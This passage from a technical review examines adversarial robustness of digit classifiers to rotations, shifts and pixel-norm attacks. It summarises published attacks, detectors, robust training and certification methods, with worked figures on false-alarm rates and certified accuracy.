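The L2 distance a shift produces isn't proportional to the size of the shift. Moving the 2-pixel stroke by 1.5 pixels instead of 3 reduces the distance from 8.9 to 7.1, so half the shift still produces 79% of the change. The attacker can then also use half of ε for pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in their simplified problem, combining L∞ changes with shifts is stronger than using either alone, even against a linear classifier.

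A different combination uses a transformation as a trigger. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, computed one small pixel change δ for several transformation settings θᵢ at once, each with its own wrong answer yᵢ:

minimize Σ L(f(T(x + δ; θᵢ)), yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

One study attacked networks trained on ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 grey steps. A single altered image made ResNet-50, a standard network, give three different answers chosen by the attacker, depending on the image's size. The attack succeeded 87.2% of the time at around half the original size, 98.7% at about full size and 99.6% at around one and a half times the original size. An attacker can also alter an image so that the network classifies it normally at full size and misclassifies it only after software shrinks it. In principle, an attacker could use an uploaded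 digit to exploit a service's resizing step in this way, although the experiments didn't include digits.

All these combinations require control over individual pixels, so they are more relevant to uploaded files than to digits written on paper. Someone with a pen could tilt a digit and perhaps add a few specks, but Tramèr and colleagues don't report accuracy for rotation and flipped pixels without the gradient attack.

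### Testing one network against several kinds of change

Recent studies more often test the same network against several kinds of change, but few include both pixel-norm attacks and a worst-case search over transformations. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers six datasets and 23 kinds of change. Twelve are attacks, four under each of three pixel norms. The other 11 are common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. These include elastic distortion but not rotation or translation.

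*TestifAI* (2026) evaluates a digit classifier under brightness, zoom, motion blur and shear. To check its predictions of robustness, the researchers applied every setting to every test image. This tests those transformations thoroughly, but the paper doesn't test pixel-norm attacks on digits.

Other studies vary only the norm. *Generalist++* (2025) cites earlier evidence that robustness drops sharply when the training and test norms differ. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell when attacks combined L1, L2 and L∞ changes.

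*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026), which studies photographs, considers the broadest mixture of attacks: L∞ and L2 attacks, colour changes, bent images and changes made through a generative model. It compares ways of training one network against several attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Training method | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy under colour attack |
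| --- | --- | --- |
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

RAMP matches a network trained only on L∞ attacks when facing those attacks, but it has almost no resistance to colour changes. MNG is instead weak against L∞ attacks. TaFD estimates which kind of attack an image contains, then processes the image with filters learned for that kind. It balances the two kinds of robustness better, but its L∞ accuracy is still about half of RAMP's.

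Xie and colleagues attribute the conflict to the size of the gradient. To separate two classes, a network's output must change by a certain amount along some useful direction u. If colour changes must not affect the output, only the part of u perpendicular to the colour directions can contribute, so the gradient has to be larger there. Suppose u has length 1, with a component of 0.8 along the colour directions and 0.6 perpendicular to them. The smallest sufficient gradient is then 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as long as it would be without the colour constraint, and small pixel changes have a correspondingly larger effect. The same reasoning should apply to very small rotations and shifts, which also change the pixels along only a few directions. For the larger rotations and shifts used in digit attacks, the 2019 experiments of Tramèr and Boneh still seem to be the most direct evidence.

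### The case for and against norm bounds

One argument for norm bounds is that they are precise and easy to check. Subtracting one image from another shows whether the change is within ε. Research groups that use the same norm and ε test against the same set of changes, and mathematicians can prove that no change in the set fools a network. The bounds also provide a simple setting for studying attacks and defences. Tramèr and colleagues used L∞ attacks for this purpose in 2017, but said that L∞ robustness is not the final goal of secure machine learning.

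Schott and colleagues argue that PGD training "overfits" to the L∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh call that criticism somewhat unfair, because Mądry and colleagues trained their network to resist L∞ changes and it does resist them. The defence shouldn't be blamed for failing against changes it wasn't trained to resist, although users may still overestimate what it does.

The ranking of two defenses can depend on the ε chosen for the comparison. At ε = 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues beats Binary-ABS by 88% to 77% in accuracy under attack, but Schott and colleagues point out that Binary-ABS would be well ahead at 0.35. They therefore prefer to report the median size of the smallest successful change, which requires no choice of ε but still depends on the norm.

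A limit on rotation and translation, such as "at most 30° and 3 pixels", is as exact as a norm bound, and a grid search can test it thoroughly. But norm bounds have the practical advantage of leaving fewer details unspecified. Checking whether one image is a permitted rotation of another requires a search, and the result depends on how the software interpolates and fills the empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with one way of filling the corners lost considerable accuracy when tested with another.

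The main objection to pixel-norm attacks is that a norm bound covers the wrong set of images. It excludes a digit whose stroke has shifted, and Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that it can include changes that turn one digit into another. On MNIST, a network can also resist attacks within the bound largely by thresholding pixel values, which doesn't help it recognize a digit that has moved.

Replacing the norm with a list of transformations solves only part of this problem, because a network that resists rotations and shifts may still fail when the writer uses a thicker pen. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) leave open whether anyone can list every type of adversarial change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that defences against particular transformations generally exploit properties of those transformations, so they don't provide a method for handling other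 natural changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that each additional attack space makes a universally robust network harder to train.

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, keep an exact bound but change the measure of distance. They describe a pixel change δ through many overlapping wave patterns, each with its own position, frequency and orientation, and require

δᵀMδ ≤ ε²

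where the matrix M combines the wave patterns with weights that stop redundant ones from dominating. They cite evidence that norms based on such patterns are closer to human perception than ordinary pixel norms. The bound is still easy to check, and PGD can still project onto it. In their tests on photographs, the resulting attacks fooled networks more often than the pixel and frequency attacks they used for comparison, while preserving the structure of the image. However, the measure still compares two images position by position, so a digit that has moved by 3 pixels would probably remain far from the original.

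## Whether transformed digits can be detected as attacks

A detector checks each input separately from the classifier and flags it if it looks abnormal. It usually computes a score s(x) and flags the input when s(x) reaches a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also flags more clean images, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

A detector for digits can check whether the classifier's answer changes after a slight rotation, whether the image is improbable under a model of normal digits, or whether a measured property such as tilt or stroke width is outside its usual range. Most published experiments used pixel-norm attacks, so their implications for tilted, thickened or noisy digits must partly be inferred.

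### Comparing answers on turned copies

An optimised pixel change depends on exact positions. Rotating an image by 10° moves a stroke tip that is 10 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels, which is enough to misalign the pattern but leaves the digit readable. Dang and Matsui (2019), in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this on 20 MNIST images. They altered ten 1s to make LeNet-5 classify them as 8 and ten 6s to make it classify them as 9, then rotated each image by up to 90°. For one of the 1s, the probability of the correct class rose from 0.22% to 99.3% at 39°. They used the correct answer to pick the best angle for each image, which a real system can't do, but a detector only needs to check whether rotation changes the predicted class.

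Tian, Yang and Cai (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, built a detector of adversarial examples for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It makes 45 copies of each image by combining nine shifts of up to 2 pixels with five rotations, which for MNIST are −30°, −15°, 0°, 15° and 30°. The classifier computes ten scores for each copy, and a small network uses all 450 scores to classify the image as an attack or not. They trained this network on the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong answer.

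The detector caught nearly 99% of these attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. It also caught 98.9% of FGSM attacks at ε = 0.3, which were not in its training data. The test excluded misclassified clean images and failed attacks, which probably made it easier to tell clean images from attacks.

The detector caught almost nothing when the attacker included it in the gradient computation. Tian and colleagues then varied each angle randomly by up to 5° every time the detector ran. On MNIST, this version caught 85% of the informed attacks with the lowest confidence setting, and the attacker needed a larger change, with an average L2 size of 2.55 instead of 1.94. The protection depended on the attacker preparing for one fixed set of angles. When the detector used those same angles, it caught none of the attacks. An attacker could instead average over many random angles, and Tian and colleagues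 cite earlier work in which Athalye and Sutskever produced adversarial examples that survived rotation and zooming. Detectors tested only on unaware attackers have often failed later, and results on MNIST may not transfer to other images.

Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, used a simpler test that requires no second network:

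1. Record the classifier's answer and its confidence.
2. Rotate the image by 0.5° and measure how much the confidence in that answer changes.
3. Repeat this for 60 angles in steps of 0.5°.
4. Raise an alarm if the change at any angle exceeds the average for clean images by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

The detection test was evaluated only against FGSM, on ImageNet photographs from 15 classes, such as submarines, lighthouses and airliners. Rotating a photograph by 0.5° changed the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.5 percentage points for clean photographs and 32.9 for attacked ones. The complete test caught 79.3% of attacked images and passed 97% of clean ones. Versions that used shear, scaling or shifts caught 90%, 85.3% and 93.7% of attacked images, respectively, and all passed every clean image. The classifier had been trained on randomly transformed photographs, which helps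 explain why its predictions on clean images were so stable.

In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got much weaker results with single transformations, also on ImageNet. They compared the classifier's full list of probabilities before and after one rotation of 10°, 20° or 30° in either direction. Depending on the angle, the test caught 88% to 96% of Carlini–Wagner attacks but only 52% to 79% of attacks that take repeated small FGSM steps. It also wrongly flagged 10% to 27% of clean images.

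### What turning does to a tilted digit

Detectors that transform an image and check whether the classifier's label changes rely on clean images keeping their label under the same small transformations that a rotation attack exploits. For example, a detector could rotate each digit by every angle from −30° to 30° in steps of 2° and flag it if any rotation changes the label. This would catch almost every successful attack that rotated a correctly classified digit by one of those angles, because one of the detector's rotations would restore the original digit, apart from slight blurring.

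However, the detector would also flag every clean digit that the network misclassifies at any of the angles, and these are the same digits on which a grid search over rotation succeeds. For the standard network of Engstrom and colleagues, it would therefore flag 28.5% of correctly classified clean digits, or 73.8% if shifts were included, as in their full grid. Training the network to tolerate rotation would reduce the false alarms, but it would also leave fewer successful attacks to detect.

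A less strict rule might turn the digit by only a few degrees, or require several copies to disagree. It would cause fewer false alarms but miss attacks on the most fragile digits. If the network gives a particular 4 the same wrong label at every angle from 10° to 30°, an attacker can tilt it by 20°, and turning it another 5° either way won't change the label. Rotation attacks that work only over a narrow range of angles are the easiest to catch, but they are also the hardest to carry out with a pen.

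Rotating a thickened digit leaves its strokes thick, so the answer should change only if the classifier was already close to choosing another class. A similar test for thickness would have to make the strokes thinner and thicker. Rotation can reduce random noise, however, because interpolation averages neighbouring pixels. Halfway between two pixels, the standard deviation of independent noise falls by a factor of √2, or about 29%. If noise caused the error, rotating the image may therefore restore the correct answer and raise an alarm.

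### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 3% sounds low, but most systems receive far more clean images than attacks. If a share r of all inputs are attacks, the detector catches a share d of them, and it flags a share f of clean inputs, then

share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

If one input in a thousand were an attack, the rotation test of Mekala and colleagues would produce 0.79 real alarms and 999 × 0.03 = 29.97 false ones per thousand inputs, so only 2.6% of its alarms would be real. If one input in ten were an attack, 75% would be real. For at least half of the alarms to be real at one attack per thousand, the test could flag no more than about one clean image in 1,260.

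The versions that passed 100% of clean images don't necessarily meet that standard. The test set had 2,000 images. If half were clean and none raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The shift test would then produce about three false alarms for every real one. At least one of the 1,000 clean images used to set its threshold was also far over the limit. The smallest shift changed the confidence for that image by 74.8 points, while the threshold at that step was about 11.

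Test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images can hide this problem. Liu and colleagues combined nine transformations into one detector, which caught 94% of attacks, and 92% of its alarms were real. Half of their test images were attacks, so these figures imply that the detector flagged about 8% of clean images. If one image in a thousand were an attack, about 1% of its alarms would be real.

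### How likely the image is under a model of digits

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used a classifier that can also judge whether an image looks like a normal digit. A generative classifier learns the joint probability p(x, y) of an image x and a class y, and chooses the class with the highest value. The researchers tested three rules for rejecting an image:

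- The image is improbable whatever its class: −log p(x) > δ.
- The image is improbable as an example of the predicted class F(x): −log p(x, F(x)) > δ, with a separate δ for each class.
- The classifier's ten probabilities differ too much from their average pattern for the predicted class.

If an attack makes the classifier label a 4 as a 9, for example, the second rule should reject the image because it doesn't look like a typical 9. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of clean training images.

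On MNIST, the generative classifiers detected L∞ attacks at ε = 0.3 and above, where the changes were plainly visible. The rule based on the ten probabilities caught over 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks. Many of the successful Carlini–Wagner attacks produced ambiguous digits, such as 4s that resembled 9s, so some of the misclassifications may not have been real errors. Detection worked less well on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, where the two likelihood rules missed attacks with visible distortion.

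Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and chose how much weight to give to evading it. The table shows results for PGD attacks at ε = 0.2 on one of their MNIST classifiers, with the second rejection rule. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Attack | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | All images misclassified without an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
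| Standard | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14.4% |
| Adapted to the classifier's random sampling | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| Also avoids detection, weight 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| Also avoids detection, weight 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Also avoids detection, weight 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't defeat both the classifier and the detector, because avoiding one makes it harder to fool the other. This trade-off exists, but at weight 1 the attacker still gets past both on more than a fifth of the images, compared with a seventh for the standard attack. They report the same accuracy and detection rate for another classifier at this weight, which may be a copying error. At weight 0.1, where the two classifiers' figures differ, the undetected share is still higher than under the standard attack for both.

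The experiments didn't include rotated or thickened digits. MNIST contains slanted handwriting and many stroke widths, so a model trained on it should give a moderately tilted or thick digit an ordinary probability. The dataset has almost no background noise, so noise should be easier to detect. The rule that compares the image with its predicted class might catch a tilted 4 labelled as a 6, but it might miss a leaning 1 labelled as a 7, because the 1 may really resemble a 7.

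### Nine detectors on corrupted digits

The most direct evidence comes from *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), which tested nine detectors on MNIST-C. Each detector learned what normal digits look like from the standard training set, then scored clean and corrupted test images. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted digit gets a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% for guessing.

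| Corruption | Kernel density | Autoencoder | Generative adversarial network | Median of all nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 37.1% | 53.4% | 93.2% | 53.4% |
| Shear | 49.9% | 70.6% | 94.9% | 58.2% |
| Scale | 5.0% | 40.4% | 68.1% | 20.7% |
| Translation | 76.2% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Shot noise | 41.6% | 99.7% | 96.7% | 81.5% |
| Impulse noise | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
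| Motion blur | 8.1% | 95.1% | 100.0% | 43.4% |

The kernel density detector scores an image by its distance from the training images. The autoencoder detector compresses and reconstructs the image, then measures the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The third detector uses a generative adversarial network trained on normal digits.

Eight of the nine detectors scored between 24.9% and 65.5% on rotation, so most were close to guessing or worse. Shifts were much easier to detect, probably because every MNIST digit has its centre of mass in nearly the same place. Almost all the detectors caught impulse noise easily.

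An AUC below 50% means that the detector usually rated corrupted digits as more normal than clean ones. Interpolation can cause this. Take a one-pixel stroke, (0, 1, 0, 0), and its blurred version after a half-pixel shift, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The L2 distance to a training stroke at (0, 0, 0, 1) is 1.41 for the sharp stroke and 1.22 for the blurred one. Blurring brings the stroke closer to all training strokes except those in the same place as the sharp stroke. The kernel density detector may therefore rate a blurred digit as unusually normal, which fits its AUC of 8.1% for motion blur.

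Reversing the rule would catch these digits but miss impulse noise. Li and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to reject images with suspiciously high likelihood, but they did not test it.

The best rotation detector, at 93.2%, is still not reliable enough for rare attacks. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of clean digits would catch about 68% of rotated ones. If one input in a thousand were an attack, about 1.3% of the flagged digits would be attacks.

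An attacker who finds several rotation angles that fool the classifier could also choose the one with the lowest abnormality score. There appear to be no published tests of a detector on digits rotated to angles found by an attacker's search, or on digits with altered stroke thickness, which MNIST-C doesn't include.

### Measuring tilt, width and noise

A detector could also measure a digit's properties directly and flag any value outside the normal range. The deskewing formula estimates slant, Castro and colleagues' program estimates stroke width, and the centre of mass shows whether the digit has shifted.

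Flagging digits that fall outside the normal range should catch extreme changes but leave room for moderate ones. Suppose the tilt of unaltered digits is normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10°. A limit of 20° in either direction would flag about 5% of them. An attacker could still turn an upright digit by 19°, or turn a digit that leans 10° to the left by 29° to the right, since both would end up at 19°, inside the limit.

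The normal range also depends on the digit. An upright 7 has a slanted downstroke and a bar at the top, so its estimated slant differs from that of a 1. The detector has only the classifier's prediction to identify the digit, and that prediction is wrong after a successful attack. If the classifier labels a tilted 1 as a 7 and the detector therefore compares it with normal 7s, its slant may fall within the normal range.

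Detecting unusual stroke width has the same problem. If most writers produce strokes of about 3 pixels, a limit could flag 6-pixel strokes, but it would also flag honest people who use a marker. A detector could find noise by counting grey or isolated pixels in the background. This works well on MNIST, where the background is almost blank, but a detector tuned on MNIST might flag nearly every page from an ordinary scanner.

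A system can often correct a property it has measured instead of raising an alarm, as centring does for position and deskewing does for slant. Detection is more useful when correction would be unreliable, for example when ink has filled the loop of a 6.

### Two claims that transformation attacks are harder to detect

Xiao and colleagues write that the bent digits produced by stAdv are "more difficult to detect with current defense systems". However, they tested only adversarially trained classifiers, a blurring step and human judges, not a detector. stAdv fooled the adversarially trained MNIST networks far more often than FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded on at most 9% of images. This shows that the bent digits are harder to classify correctly than digits altered by the other two attacks, but a detector might still flag them.

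Blurring restored the correct answer on 59% to 80% of the bent digits, so a detector that compared the classifier's answers before and after blurring would have flagged at least roughly that share. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because the paper doesn't report how often blurring changes the answer on clean digits. To evade this detector, an attacker would need a digit that gets the same wrong answer with and without blurring.

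There is some quantitative support for the claim about the latent-code attack, which changes one number in a learned description of a digit. Wang and colleagues report an average latent distance of 2.23 between the codes of an original digit and its attacked version, compared with 7.01 when the attacker changes the whole code randomly. A better decoder reduced the distance to 1.16. They simulated stronger and weaker defences by changing the largest distance allowed.

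Computing these distances requires the original digit, but a real detector receives only the altered one. The distances still show how large the change is. If the 20 numbers in the code are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the codes of two unrelated digits are typically about √40, or 6.3, apart. The random attack therefore changes the code about as much as replacing the digit with an unrelated one would. The structured attack changes one number by about 2.2 standard deviations.

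Wang and colleagues suggest that a defender could train the same kind of encoder and learn a normal range for each of the 20 numbers it outputs. To flag only 5% of normal digits, each range would have to extend about 3 standard deviations either side of the average. A number that starts at its average and moves by 2.23 standard deviations would stay inside its range. Tightening every range to 2.23 would catch that change but flag about 41% of normal digits. This supports the claim that the structured attack is harder to detect by this method, but Wang and colleagues report no detector with a measured false-alarm rate.

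### An unusual digit or a deliberate attack

All these detectors measure how unusual or unstable an image is. Whether someone attacked the system is a separate question, because a careless writer and an attacker can produce the same tilted 4. For a given image x, Bayes' rule gives

odds of attack after seeing x = odds of attack before × p(x | attack) / p(x | no attack)

Among inputs containing noise optimised against a particular network, a very large fraction are attacks, since a scanner would almost never produce that exact pattern by chance. The fraction is much smaller for tilted digits. Suppose every attacker tilts a digit by at least 25°, and one honest writer in a hundred does the same. With one attack per thousand inputs, about 9% of the strongly tilted digits would be attacks, even with a perfect measurement of tilt.

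Whether a detector should flag an unusual image also depends on the detector's purpose. In *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), the detectors learn from 3s, some shifted or blurred, and must distinguish 3s from 8s even when the images have stripes, changed brightness or outlined strokes. A corrupted 3 counts as normal in this test but would count as an anomaly in the nine-detector comparison.

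In mail sorting, the reason for an alarm may hardly matter, because a clerk can read the digit whether the writer was careless or malicious. The number of alarms that clerks can handle determines the detection threshold. If a detector has a 3% chance of flagging each clean digit, independently of the others, it flags at least one digit in about 14% of clean five-digit postcodes. Clerks might be able to check that many, but the alarms would be weak grounds for accusing the senders of an attack.

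Evidence of intent has to come from outside the image itself. Ten copies of the same digit at different angles, uploaded within a minute, are hard to explain as careless handwriting. An attacker who first tries the angles on a similar network and then submits only one image leaves no such evidence.

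## Training and certifying classifiers against transformations

A mail sorter has less need to detect tilted digits if its classifier reads them correctly. The network whose accuracy fell to 26.02% under the full grid of rotations and shifts was trained only on ordinary MNIST images. Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks trained in other ways, and their best combination of methods kept 98.47% accuracy on the same grid.

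### Augmentation, worst-of-10 training and voting

Random augmentation is the simplest method. Every time a training image comes up, the trainer rotates and shifts it by random amounts, keeps its label and updates the weights as usual.

Worst-of-10 training is adversarial training with the worst-of-10 attack in place of PGD. At each step, the trainer runs the current network on ten randomly transformed versions of each image and updates the weights using only the version with the highest loss. This finds rare failures more often than random augmentation, but training takes about six times as long. A full grid search at each step would find more failures but could multiply the training time by hundreds.

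Voting leaves the network unchanged. The system makes several copies of each image, then randomly rotates each copy by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of the image's width (1.4 pixels). It classifies the copies and outputs the most common answer.

In the table, "wider range" means training used rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to 4 pixels. The attack always stayed within 30° and 3 pixels.

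| Training | Clean accuracy | Full grid | Full grid, with voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 99.31% | 26.02% | 18.80% |
| Augmentation, attack range | 99.53% | 95.79% | 95.32% |
| Augmentation, wider range | 99.34% | 96.95% | 97.65% |
| Worst-of-10, attack range | 99.48% | 97.32% | 96.95% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 99.42% | 97.88% | 98.47% |

Plain augmentation cuts the number of errors on 10,000 test images from 7,398 with standard training to 421. Worst-of-10 training over the same range leaves 268, and the best combination leaves 153. Clean accuracy hardly changes. With only one network of each kind, the small differences among these methods are much less certain than the gap between them and standard training.

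The remaining failures are also harder to find. Ten random tries caused only 167 errors on the network trained with augmentation over the attack range, less than half the number that grid search found.

Voting made the standard network worse, and Engstrom and colleagues don't explain why. They do note that if an attacker tilts a digit by 30°, the vote may include copies tilted by up to 45°. About half of the copies would be tilted by more than 30°, where the standard network probably fails more often, so a wrong digit can win the vote. The other rows fit this explanation, since voting slightly lowered accuracy for both networks trained within 30° and raised it for both networks trained up to 40°, whose training covered most of the copies.

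Randomness may also help the attacker. If the system draws new copies for each submission, an attacker who tries 775 settings has 775 chances for the vote to go wrong at random. Still, voting doesn't always hurt a network with standard training, and on CIFAR-10 it raised such a network's accuracy from 2.82% to 7.85%.

### Changes missing from the training data

All of these networks trained on the kind of change that the attacker later used. To test what happens when the defender guesses the wrong kind of change, Mu and Gilmer continued training their plain network on 30 of their 31 candidate corruptions and tested it on the one they had left out.

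On the MNIST-C benchmark, the published mean accuracy is 91.21% without augmentation, 92.58% when training omits the tested corruption and 97.60% when it includes all 31 corruptions. These means include the clean images, which the last row of the table excludes.

| Tested corruption | No augmentation | Tested corruption left out | All 31 included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 56.33% | 87.39% | 96.88% |
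| Canny edges | 67.17% | 73.98% | 95.72% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 96.57% | 96.38% |
| Rotation | 93.73% | 94.33% | 97.39% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 94.99% | 97.75% |
| Scale | 96.01% | 85.40% | 97.54% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 75.36% | 98.21% |
| Mean of the 15 | 90.68% | 92.15% | 97.50% |

The average gain came entirely from translation. On the other 14 corruptions, training that left out the tested corruption lowered mean accuracy by about 0.6 points. Training on many corruptions therefore gave no general protection against a new one.

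Translation probably improved because several of the other corruptions, such as rotation, shear and elastic distortion, also move strokes. Performance on stripe may have fallen because stripe inverts a vertical band of the image, while one of the other 30 corruptions inverts the whole image. A network that has learned to treat a bright background as a sign of complete inversion could misclassify an image with only one inverted band.

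Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise, which raised mean accuracy on MNIST-C, also helped against pixel-norm attacks. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.2% under L2 changes of up to 1.5, and from 55.8% to 73.6% under L∞ changes of up to 0.1. The training didn't help much with geometric transformations, where accuracy rose only from 92% to 93% on rotated digits and stayed the same on sheared and rescaled ones.

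In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang found a similar pattern on photographs from ten classes. Training on rotations raised accuracy under other geometric attacks by an average of 21 percentage points, but under noise, blur, lighting and weather attacks by only 2 to 5 points. They also report that one random transformation per training image worked about as well as worst-of-10 training. On ImageNet, however, Engstrom and colleagues measured 32.90% accuracy under the full grid after augmentation and 52.76% after worst-of-10 training. The evaluation may explain part of the disagreement, because Sehwag and colleagues tried only 50 random settings of one transformation at a time.

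### Why rotation is hard to certify

Certification proves that the classifier gives the right answer at every angle in a range. Testing on a grid can't prove this, because a classifier that is right at every 2° step may still be wrong at 13.7°. The accuracy measured by a search is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and the certified share of images is a lower limit.

Under an L∞ bound, each pixel can vary independently between x − ε and x + ε, so the permitted images form a box. Rotated versions of a digit instead form a curve through the 784-dimensional space of images. Each pixel in a rotated image takes its value from a position in the original that depends on the sine and cosine of the angle. That value is interpolated from four original pixels, and a different four are used whenever the position crosses a pixel boundary. The curve also isn't convex, since averaging a digit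 tilted to the left with the same digit tilted to the right gives two overlapping digits instead of one upright digit.

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, enclose short pieces of the curve in boxes:

1. Cut the range of angles into small intervals.
2. For each interval, compute a lower and an upper bound on the value of every pixel.
3. Carry these bounds through the network, layer by layer, to get bounds on the ten scores.
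4. Accept the interval if the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all the others.
5. Certify the image if every interval passes.

Suppose a class's score is 2x₁ − x₂, where pixel x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The score's lower bound is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its upper bound is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If a rival class has a fixed score of 0.6, the proof fails because the lower bound is below 0.6. But if both pixels brighten together at the same rate as the digit turns, the score only rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the classifier is right throughout. The proof fails in this case because the box formed by the two pixel ranges includes combinations of values that no rotation produces.

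Smaller intervals reduce this problem. If a stroke tip is 10 pixels from the centre, a 1° rotation moves it about 0.17 pixels, so nearby pixel values change only slightly. A 6° rotation moves it about one pixel, which can change a pixel from blank to full ink.

### Bounds that follow the angle

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, keep track of how the pixels change together. Their tool, Super-DeepG, bounds each pixel between two straight lines:

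A₁·θ + B₁ ≤ pixel value at angle θ ≤ A₂·θ + B₂

The tool first fits the lines to pixel values at a few sampled angles. A pixel's true value could still cross a line between samples, so the tool computes a limit K on how fast the gap between the value and the line can change with the angle. If it checks the middle of an interval of width w, the gap elsewhere in the interval can be smaller by at most K·w/2. The tool then moves the line outwards where necessary so that the bound holds at every angle. In the example with two pixels, straight lines describe the changes exactly, so the proof succeeds.

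Yang and colleagues also train networks to be easier to certify. For each training image, they pick a random angle θ and a small interval around it, then minimize

κ · L(scores at θ, y) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores in the interval, y)

The worst-case scores combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for the others. The parameter κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and certification. Ordinary augmentation uses only the first term.

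The table gives the share of test images for which the proof succeeded. An image that the network already misclassifies counts as a failure.

| Study | Permitted changes | Images | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Rotation of up to 30° | 10,000 | 94.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Shifts of up to 2 pixels along each axis | 10,000 | 89.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rotation of up to 5°, with small changes in size, contrast and brightness | 10,000 | 92.6% |
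| Cohen and colleagues, network from Yang and colleagues | Rotation of up to 30° | 10,000 | 94.3% |
| Cohen and colleagues, network with PGD training and augmentation | Rotation of up to 30° | 100 | 98.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues, another network of that kind | Shifts of up to 1 pixel along each axis | 100 | 98.0% |

The 98.0% for rotation includes every image that the network classified correctly before rotation, so the worst-case accuracy on those 100 images is exactly 98.0%. As an estimate for the whole test set, it has a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to almost 100%. The 94.3% result has much less statistical uncertainty.

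With intervals of 6° instead of 1°, Super-DeepG certified only 86% of the same 100 images on the same network. The network was just as robust in both tests, so the additional failures came from looser bounds. A low certified rate may therefore reflect a weak proof method rather than a vulnerable network. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this ambiguity with a method whose failures always correspond to real errors. In the paper's tests on 100 MNIST images, geometric augmentation, convolutional layers and greater depth each increased the amount of change a network could tolerate.

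Neither Yang and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues certified the full combination of 30° rotations and 3-pixel shifts. Dividing that range into intervals of 1° and 0.2 pixels would produce 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 boxes per image, compared with 60 for rotation alone.

Certification also extends to changes of viewpoint. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) bounds the pixel values of a flat object when the camera turns or moves. Such camera movement can make one side of a digit look larger than the other, and it resembles photographing an envelope by hand more closely than rotating the finished image does.

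### Smoothing over angles

Randomised smoothing turns voting into a method with a guarantee. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the network gives most often when random changes are applied to the image. Suppose these changes are rotations drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The most common class has probability at least p₁, and every other class has probability at most p₂. If the attacker first rotates the image by α, the distribution of angles only moves by α, and the smoothed answer stays the same as long as

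|α| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 15°, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the answer is safe for rotations of up to about 35°.

This argument assumes that two rotations in a row equal one larger rotation. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that interpolation and rounding break this assumption. A simpler example is a shift, where moving the stroke (0, 1, 0, 0) by half a pixel twice gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), while moving it by one pixel gives (0, 0, 1, 0). A proof must therefore also bound the interpolation error.

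*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies classifiers against rotation by sampling many angles. It computes how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest sampled image, then checks that the smoothed classifier tolerates a pixel change of that size. It certified 97.0% accuracy on MNIST for rotations of up to 50° combined with brightness changes of up to 20%.

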